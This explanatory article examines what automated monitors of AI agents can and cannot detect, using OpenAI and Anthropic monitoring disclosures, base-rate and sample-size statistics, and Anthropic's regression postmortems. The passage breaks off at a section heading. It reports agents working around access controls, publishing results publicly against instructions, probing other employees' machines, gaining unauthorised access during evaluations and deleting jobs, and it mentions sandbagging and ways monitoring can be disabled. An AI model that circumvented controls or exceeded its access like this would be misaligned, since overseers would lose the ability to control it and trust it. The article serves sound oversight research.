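# Harms that automated monitoring of AI agents is poorly placed to detect

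## What does an automated monitor see, and what is it asked to flag?

Automated monitoring of AI agents means using one AI model to check the work of another. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes. It can use software tools to open files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Agents now work for hours or days, and a large company runs far more of them than its staff could follow by reading. Some AI developers therefore use a second model to check the records of their own agents' work and pass the sessions that look wrong to people. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both described such systems publicly in 2026.

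Automated monitors look for misconduct, such as an agent opening a folder without permission. Many possible harms don't look like that. An agent's code may get slightly worse from one version to the next. An answer may be plausible but misleading. Researchers who rely on a model may get worse at judging which results to believe. Someone who talks to a model every evening may get flattery instead of an honest opinion, or come to depend on the model. Whether a monitor could catch any of this depends first on what it can see and what its developers asked it to find.

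### One session, from the task to the human reviewer

A monitor examines trajectories, which are full records of individual agent sessions. Each trajectory contains the instructions, the reasoning the model writes while working out what to do next (usually called the chain of thought), its tool calls and their results, and its final output. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.

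Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a nightly data job run faster. The trajectory opens with that request and the company's standing instructions for all its coding agents. In its chain of thought, the agent reasons that the job is probably slow because it reads the same table twice. The agent makes a tool call that returns the script's text. It then edits the script, runs the tests, finds that one test needs a folder the agent can't access, tries something else, runs the tests again and ends with a short summary. The trajectory may run to hundreds of steps, but the engineer probably reads only the summary.

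A trajectory monitor reads the record of an agent's whole session. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses on its own staff's agents and made public in March 2026. The monitor runs on OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full conversation, including the chain of thought and tool results. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and a severity level. A flag is a judgement that a trajectory deserves a warning, a pause or human review. Staff investigate only the flagged sessions, which OpenAI argues limits how much of their colleagues' work people have to read. It also means that normally nobody reviews a session that the monitor doesn't flag.

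OpenAI started with coding agents because they can reach some of the company's systems, read the documentation and code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

In one case from Tarre's account, a monitor flagged an agent that had met an access restriction, tried several ways around it, and eventually switched to an approach that respected it. Someone reading the agent's final summary would probably have missed the earlier attempts. OpenAI's staff investigated and found that their own standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour. They rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

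### What OpenAI found in five months

According to Tarre, OpenAI ran the system for five months over tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations, at most about one in ten thousand, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff stage bad behaviour to test the defences. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim of its own.

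So low a rate could mean that the agents seldom did anything that deserved a moderate alert, or that the monitor missed a good deal. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. In a controlled test where an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, the latest monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI added that this test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects. Experimenters can also count the misses in a sabotage test because they know which agents they told to do harm, whereas nobody has a complete record of which of the tens of millions of ordinary working sessions involved misbehaviour.

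### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI announced a further change in July 2026 and explained it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had given a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. When the model met an obstacle that would have stopped earlier models, it often kept looking for a way past. In one case it published results in a public code repository although it had been told to post them only to an internal channel. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and kept trying after a control had stopped it. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

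The controls that fell short check each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and prompting the user to approve sensitive ones. An agent that works for days can take many steps that are each acceptable alone but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI described the missing question as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

OpenAI's new monitor reads the trajectory as the session runs and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false. The March system differed mainly in timing: it already had the full conversation, but read it after the session ended, when any damage would have been done. OpenAI did not explain how the two systems relate.

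To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of these misses, the model, without a good reason, logged in to other running machines assigned to the same user and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees. The result is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI gave no catch rate or number of replays and noted that a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

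In the second incident, the model wrote openly, in both its comments to the user and its chain of thought, that it was working around a control. Any system that read the whole record had access to that evidence. Work that is merely a bit worse than it should be comes with no such statement, because the model may not have detected anything wrong.

### Anthropic, Google and the limits of coverage

Anthropic samples where OpenAI aims to read nearly everything. Anthropic, in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, described two monitors that work offline, that is, after the event. One reads only what the agent wrote. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent in mid-task includes the instructions and the earlier steps. A commentary on the company's next report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out the shares of internal traffic that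 each of them covered by the summer:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking (a long chain of thought) from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
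| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor is more likely to review at least one call from a long session than these percentages suggest. If the software picks each tool call independently with a probability of 25%, a session with ten such calls has a 94% chance of being reviewed at least once. At 0.2%, a session with a hundred calls has only about an 18% chance.

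According to Anthropic's April figures, the two monitors flagged roughly 1% of the internal traffic they processed. Other software then filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic acknowledged that the coverage was incomplete and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring.

ai.rud.is recounts an episode from the August report that shows what incomplete coverage means in practice. An employee whose AI use fell outside both logging and monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's staff learned of the unmonitored agents because the jobs were gone. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this, since no monitoring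 record exists. Missing jobs are at least conspicuous. Had the same agents spent the week writing mediocre analysis, there would have been no deletion to give them away.

A larger gap lay in evaluations, the tests that developers and outside firms run on models, several of which ended with Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, based on what the company itself had reported, dates the first of these incidents to April 2026 and notes that nobody detected it for about three months. The company started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents arose in third-party test environments, so they are weak evidence about how well the monitors perform on the staff's coding sessions. But they show that a company can hold a transcript of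 a serious incident for months without any person or machine reading it to look for such incidents.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring work had "missed" evaluations, especially third-party ones. It extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. For its test environments, it also built a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. The same post reports that automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, but that in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. Those flags concerned environments rather than agents' sessions, but in both kinds of review a person decides whether a warning deserves attention. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic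 wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance.

METR, an outside non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about their use. In the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wrote that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, varied in quality, and could fail against someone set on disabling or fooling them. The summary does not separate the four companies, so it cannot be used to judge Google's monitors in particular.

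### What counts as wrong

The published descriptions agree fairly well on what these monitors are for, which is mostly to detect broken constraints, unauthorised access and deception. Tarre reports that OpenAI's March monitor looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI's July monitor looks for agents getting around constraints and boundaries. METR arranges the agent incidents it collected along two axes, overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done).

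The material a developer uses to test its monitor also indicates what the monitor is for, perhaps better than a mission statement does. Anthropic's test sets contain staged attacks, hidden side tasks, scheming, reckless actions and security risks. A monitor could get a perfect score on all of them and still be useless for telling good analysis from poor.

These targets do not include the quality of an agent's work, the soundness of its judgement or its effects on the user. OpenAI's phrase about the user's intent could be read to cover them, since nobody intends to receive sloppy code, but the company reports finding a different problem under that heading, agents that are too eager to get past restrictions.

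Anthropic makes this omission deliberately. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August definition of misalignment, which covers computation that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the principles Anthropic has written for the model. An honest mistake does not qualify, and the threat model for misalignment in Anthropic's report explicitly excludes sloppy code. But one of the eight dangers the report lists is diffuse sandbagging, in which an agent does safety research badly on purpose. Whether a weak experiment falls within the threat model could therefore depend on why the agent ran it that way. thezvi objects that incidental harm matters too, and cites events at OpenAI in which most of the damage was, on his reading, incidental.

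These companies have decent practical reasons for the narrow list. They built their monitors to catch dangerous behaviour, and people have to read what the monitors flag. If one session in twenty contained mediocre work, ten million sessions would produce half a million flags, and the handful of serious incidents would be hard to find among them. A developer could easily add "poor judgement" or "flattery" to the monitor's instructions, but that would help only if the harm leaves evidence in the record that the monitor can recognise and that is strong enough within a single trajectory.

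### The comparison with employee reports

According to Tarre, OpenAI said in its March disclosure that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, and had found further incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. The further incidents are real evidence in the monitor's favour, because staff had not reported them. However, flagging everything that employees reported does not show that the monitor misses very little.

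A monitor that had already flagged every session employees caught is probably catching nearly everything, but only if the monitor and the employees detect problems independently. Ecologists make the same assumption when they estimate how many fish a lake holds. They net some fish, mark them, put them back, and net again. If half of the second catch is marked, the first net probably caught about half the fish in the lake. But if both nets have the same wide mesh, small fish slip through both, and the estimate of the share caught is far too high.

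A monitor can flag everything employees report and still miss most of what goes wrong, because employees and monitors notice similar things. Both notice an agent that deletes files, ignores an instruction or accesses something it shouldn't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions in which something went wrong, 100 contain an open breach of a rule and 900 contain subtly poor work. The monitor flags all 100 breaches and none of the poor work. Employees notice and report 20 of the breaches. The monitor has then flagged every session that employees reported, but missed 90% of the sessions in which something went wrong.

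Tarre's account also does not give the number of reports, which affects how much the result shows. Catching all of thirty reports would be statistically consistent with a monitor that misses one in ten incidents, even of the kind employees report. If there were only three reports, catching them all would establish almost nothing about how often the monitor misses such incidents.

Developers also rely on their staff to notice problems. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal use as a separate safeguard, alongside automated monitoring of coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. If an agent wrecks something, staff have a real chance of catching it even when the automated monitor doesn't. They are much less likely to catch the problem in the engineer's data job if the new script runs faster and passes its tests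 but will be very hard to maintain. The engineer would have no incident to report, and the monitor wouldn't flag the script because it breaks no rule.

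## Why can a harm be missing from every single record?

A monitor can flag a harm for the right reason only if the harm leaves evidence in the record, the monitor can recognise that evidence, and the evidence within one trajectory is strong enough to justify a warning. Deleting a colleague's files meets all three conditions, because the command is in the record, any capable language model can recognise what it does, and one instance is enough to act on. Slower and less obvious harms tend to fail at least one condition.

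### Three ordinary failures

A man asks an assistant to help him word a message to his brother. The draft is polite and says what he wanted to say. He sends it, his brother takes it badly, and the two stop speaking. By then the conversation with the assistant is over, and he doesn't go back to report what happened. Nothing in the record distinguishes this session from thousands of others in which the message did some good.

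Sometimes the record contains evidence of the harm, but the monitor lacks the information to recognize it. For example, an agent preparing a shop's monthly sales report finds 400 orders with no delivery date, treats them as errors and removes them. The orders have no delivery date because customers collected them in person, so the report now leaves out a good part of the month's sales. The record contains the deletion and the agent's reason for it, but a monitor without any information about collected orders would probably class the step as routine cleaning.

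A harm can also be a change in how often something happens. Suppose a company's customer-service agent settled 70 of every 100 requests before an update and settles 67 after it. The monitor may correctly identify every failed request. But the old version also failed 30 times in 100, and the three extra failures look just like the other 30, so the decline can't be seen in any single record.

### When most flags are wrong

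A mark has to be stronger when harmless sessions often contain something similar. Sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it doesn't flag. High sensitivity means little by itself. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the example of a medical test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity, which gives a positive result for 84% of the people who don't have the disease.

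What a reviewer wants to know is how many of the flags are right, and that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm is present. In 0.076% of the Claude conversations they analysed, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Suppose that a monitor looks for this pattern with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be a very good monitor. In 100,000 conversations it would produce these results:

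| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Pattern absent | 999 | 98,925 | 99,924 |
| Total | 1,071 | 98,929 | 100,000 |

Only 72 of the 1,071 flags are correct, or about 6.7%, because conversations without the pattern outnumber those with it by about 1,315 to one. A flag is 95 times as likely in a conversation with the pattern as in one without it, but that is too small a difference to offset the imbalance. If reviewers could read 50 flagged conversations a week, roughly the number of trajectories that Anthropic's researchers read, they would find three or four real cases.

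This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. The same holds here. Raising the monitor's sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 6.7% to 7.1%, whereas raising its specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 42%.

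Specificity that high is possible. Moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor were so rare that its false-alarm rate at that level can't have been much above 0.01%. But developers can always raise specificity by flagging less, and the monitor's miss rate in real use is uncertain. Its task was also easier, because getting around an access control looks different from ordinary work, while flattering someone can look a lot like encouraging them.

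Test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain far more bad cases than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on a detector of failed agent runs in airline and retail tasks. Failures made up 87% of the pooled test runs, and about 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct at the settings tested. At one setting, it caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. With the same error rates, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

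*PreAct-Bench* (2026) allowed for this when it tested language models as monitors for predicting unethical behaviour by agents. It assumed a base rate of 8% and set two thresholds that it called lenient. A monitor should miss no more than a quarter of the unethical trajectories, and at least 70% of its flags should be right. None of the models met both. At a base rate of 0.076%, a monitor that caught three quarters of the cases could meet the 70% threshold only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 4,000 harmless conversations.

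Developers can improve these odds by choosing where to look, as doctors do with prenatal screening. According to *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, a positive result from one common combination of tests is right about 2% of the time in young mothers, but 34% of the time in a group at higher risk. If a company could pick out conversations with a base rate of 1%, about 49% of the hypothetical monitor's flags would be right, but the monitor would miss every case outside that group.

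A second check on the flagged conversations can help too. If another monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 87% of the flags it confirmed would be right. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. For example, a novelist's dialogue between two conspirators could mislead both monitors for the same reason.

### Detecting a fall of three points

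For the customer-service agent, a single session provides far weaker evidence. A request is only 1.1 times as likely to fail under the new version as under the old one (33% against 30%). If someone thought a session was equally likely to have come from either version, learning that it failed should raise their probability that it came from the new one from 50% to only about 52%, which is too small a change for any sensible threshold to flag.

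The fall can still show up when a company compares many sessions, and a standard formula gives the number it needs. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets it out for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of tasks in each group. The value of z₁ depends on how often the company will accept a false alarm. At the usual 5% two-sided significance level, it would wrongly conclude that two equally good versions differ, in either direction, 5% of the time, and z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a difference that is really there. For 80% power it is 0.84. With success rates of 70% and 67%, the formula gives:

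n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,755

So the company needs about 3,755 scored tasks from each version, and even then it would miss a real fall of this size one time in five. (A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives almost the same answer.) The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so to detect a fall half as large, the company would need about four times as many tasks.

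The formula assumes separate tasks for each version. An offline evaluation runs a fixed set of test tasks outside real use, so a company can give both versions the same tasks. It then usually needs fewer tasks, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Tasks in real use aren't matched this way, because customers don't make every request twice.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

The figure of 3,755 is also correct only if we know for certain which tasks failed. Often another language model does the scoring. Suppose it detects 80% of failures and correctly passes 90% of successes. Of every 100 tasks by the old version, it catches 24 of the 30 failures and wrongly fails 7 of the 70 successes, so it records 31 failures. For the new version it records 33.1, so a real difference of three points is measured as 2.1.

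Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general rule. A scorer's errors multiply a true difference by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. In this case J is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. Putting the recorded rates into the sample-size formula gives about 7,740 tasks per group, roughly twice as many as before. Worse scorers drive the number up quickly:

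| Sensitivity for failures | Specificity | J | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 3,755 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 7,740 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.4 | about 26,600 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.1 | about 435,000 |

The lower rows are plausible. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models mark two other models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and measured values of J from 0.09 to 0.67. The lowest was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value guessing would give.

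A company can correct the recorded rates if it knows the scorer's error rates, which it can estimate by having people label a sample of the same answers. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision. In an example from Lee and colleagues, people had to label about 200 answers to get the uncertainty range for one success rate below ten percentage points. A range of nearly ten points is far too wide to reveal a fall of three. Lee and colleagues also tested seven AI scorers on a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none made the corrected estimate more precise than using the human labels alone. The strongest scorers came close, though, and on an easier benchmark even a fairly small model gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

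A worse problem arises if the scorer is better at catching one version's mistakes than the other's, and more data can't fix it. Suppose the updated agent fails more often but explains its failures more convincingly, so the scorer catches 70% of them instead of 80%. The true failure rate rises from 30% to 33%, but the recorded rate falls from 31% to 29.8%. The company would see a small improvement, and a larger sample would only make it more confident in that result. In practice, one of Fiedler's scorers had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers to the biology questions and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler applied a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models, one comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

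### Fifty sessions by one person are not fifty people

All these sample sizes assume that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same person usually aren't, because that person brings similar work, phrases requests the same way and has the same blind spots each time. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* illustrates the mistake of treating repeated measurements as independent with someone who wants to know whether men and women differ in height and measures one man six times and one woman six times. The twelve measurements come from only two people, and that would still be true if 200 assistants took them.

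Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for students taught in groups. For sessions grouped by person, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of sessions per person and r is the correlation between sessions by the same person. Every session counts in full if r is zero, and all of a person's sessions together count as a single observation if r is one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the latter case for groups of related test questions. In educational research r is usually between 0 and 0.2. AI sessions may not fall in the same range, but it can be used to illustrate the effect of a modest correlation.

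If 100 people each have 50 sessions and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 5,000 sessions carry about as much information as 850 independent ones. More sessions from the same people wouldn't help much, because the equivalent number of independent sessions can't exceed the number of people divided by the correlation, which here is 1,000. These 100 people could never supply the equivalent of 3,755 independent tasks, however long they used the agent. This is a problem for any company whose only users are its own staff. The loss is smaller if the same people use both versions, because the company can then compare each person's results before and after the update.

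Even a tiny correlation matters when people use a system heavily. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, an r of only 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.09 for 10 observations per group, about 2 for 100 and about 11 for 1,000. Uneven use increases the design effect further. If a few heavy users account for so many sessions that the standard deviation of sessions per person equals the average, a formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* raises the design effect for the 100 people from 5.9 to 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 460 independent sessions. The formula somewhat overstates the loss for most analyses.

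### Limits of principle and limits of design

Some harms go undetected because the record doesn't contain the information needed to detect them. No reader, however capable, could learn from the man's conversation that his brother stopped speaking to him. In other cases the information is there, but nobody set the monitor to look for it, or the monitor reads only one session at a time. A developer can remove these limits by changing the monitor's design.

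The sales report could belong on either side. If the shop's handbook explains what a missing delivery date means, the developer can give the monitor the handbook. But if the staff know what it means and have never written it down, the monitor can't learn it from the files.

Developers usually write rules or tell a language model which failures to check for, so the monitor covers only the problems they thought of. *Hodoscope* (2026) offers a partial remedy by bringing unusual patterns of agent behaviour to people's attention without a list of known problems. It exposed a flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark whose version history still contained the correct code. Agents retrieved the answers from that history in steps that anyone who knew to look could have read, and this inflated the scores of five models.

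Developers may have good reasons to limit a monitor to one session at a time. A system that has to decide immediately whether to block an action can't wait for a month of data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that real-time monitoring may best suit violations of clear rules, such as limits on the tools an agent may use. It also notes that some conduct is a problem only in the context of other agents, such as when several coordinate to set high prices. In that case, each agent's own record might show only a price rise.

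A defender of automated monitoring could fairly reply that most of these examples describe today's monitors, and that models are improving quickly and can read more at once. If a much stronger model had the company's handbooks, every session by the same user, and all the sessions from before and after an update, and were told to look for poor work and flattery as well as broken rules, the limits of design should disappear.

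This reply is largely right about recognition. A monitor that has the handbook can catch the missing orders, and a better model should also raise fewer false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.076%, a monitor with 95% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.93%, which is demanding but not absurd.

The reply works less well for small shifts. The figure of 3,755 tasks already assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes, so a more intelligent scorer could reduce it only by grading tasks more finely than pass or fail. According to Gan, detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation on a graded scale takes only about 394 cases per group. A decline that barely changes the pass rate may be that large on a scale that also measures the quality of successful work. But this method shows only that a version has got worse, not which trajectories to review. It is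 aggregate analysis, which measures patterns over many trajectories or users, and a company has to plan for it by keeping comparable records and deciding in advance what to count.

Giving a monitor more context also means less privacy for the people whose conversations supply it. Sharma and colleagues studied only single chats because of privacy restrictions, though they acknowledged that some harms are visible only across several. Privacy can be a good reason for a company not to let a monitor read everything a person has written to its assistant, even if it technically could.

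Better models can't recover information that was never recorded. Companies can reduce this problem to some extent by recording more. Better logging would have covered the agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, but it would not have covered the man's quarrel with his brother, which involved no software. If he mentions the quarrel to the assistant months later, a monitor that reads all his conversations might make the connection, but otherwise somebody would have to ask him.

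## Why do slow declines in quality get past tests, monitors and staff?

A quality regression is a drop in how well a system works after a change to the model or the software around it. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two series of regressions in its Claude models, one from August and September 2025 and one from March and April 2026. Both times, customers complained for weeks before the company found the causes, and its own tests had given no clear warning.

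### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the summer's complaints to faults in the systems that run the models. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. The error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

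Two more bugs followed in late August. The first was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English might have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The second bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results under certain conditions. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, but engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

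The token-picking bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic usually runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and gives the change to a small group of users first. Anthropic says these checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Suppose an agent writes a line with a syntax error, runs the program, reads the error message and corrects the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program counts this as a success, even though a user would have waited longer.

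Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run. A rare fault barely changes such a score. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than the rest, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.16 points. That is about a twentieth of the fall in the customer-service example, which already took thousands of tasks to detect. The tests may also not have gone through the faulty routing. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that the earlier tests mostly ran elsewhere.

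The fault affected some users badly because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. These users got repeated bad answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Users' complaints contradicted one another, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

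Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported. The people best able to recognise a fault therefore couldn't inspect most of the sessions that contained it. Automated monitoring has an advantage here, since a model could read those sessions without exposing them to the engineers, but somebody would still have to tell it what a misrouted request looks like.

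### Three changes in the spring of 2026

The next series affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026, attributes it to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
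| Text limited to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in final answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests showed that the lower reasoning effort made work slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic judged this worthwhile and told users about the change in a message inside the product. It had misjudged what users wanted, and later called the change the wrong tradeoff. An average over many tasks can also hide a larger loss on the hardest ones, and some of the loudest complaints came from people doing complex engineering.

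Anthropic tried the limit on response length internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the agent's standing instructions and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. A drop in one evaluation among many could be chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. If the drop was real, Anthropic could have found it by running the same evaluation before release.

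All three faults were in the software around the models, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the models themselves were not to blame. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected, so an evaluation that did the same would have missed the faults.

### How the agent lost track of its own reasons

The bug in how old reasoning was cleared did the strangest damage. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that, at each new turn, the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls.

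Processing a long history with every request takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a cache, a temporary copy of text they have already processed. They delete it after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns after more than an hour, they have to process the whole history again. To reduce that work, engineers decided to remove the old reasoning from the history once, when the user returned. After that, Claude Code was supposed to keep all new reasoning as before.

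Because of the bug, the software removed reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose an engineer leaves an agent at noon and returns at half past one. That morning, the agent had decided not to touch a configuration file because another program depends on it. From her next message on, each request includes only the most recent block of reasoning. The agent can still see which files it changed, but not why it left that one alone, so it may edit the file an hour later. If she sends a message during a tool call, the software treats it as a new turn, and the agent loses even its reasons for its current step.

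Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people's usage allowances run out unusually fast. Each time the bug removed part of the history, the history no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process the text again.

### Why Anthropic's staff didn't notice

Anthropic began to investigate the complaints in early March, but "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified." It said the reasoning bug was harder to reproduce because its staff were part of a message-queuing experiment that ran only on internal servers. It also said that a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

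The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, so an automated test that runs a fresh task straight through would never trigger it. The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual components and of the whole product, and everyday use by staff. Even once Anthropic was looking, it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Staff use is normally considered a demanding test, because the users are experts and can easily talk to the developers. It helped little here because the staff's version differed from the customers' in a way that mattered for this bug, so even much more internal use might not have revealed it. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get.

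One result from the investigation supports automated checking. Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code changes, using Opus 4.7 and supplying all the code needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test was easier than real reviewing in one respect, because the engineers already knew which changes to submit, and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. Still, catching such a bug before release prevents the harm to every later session, whereas a trajectory monitor could at best detect the consequences.

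Anthropic eventually said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had allowed it to find and fix the problems. But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Nolan also cites outside measurements, which deserve some caution. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates barely differ between models, and they can't show that one product declined during March. The head of another security company, TrustedSec, claimed a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. That claim is hard to assess without the method or the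 number of tasks.

### What the logs of one heavy user showed

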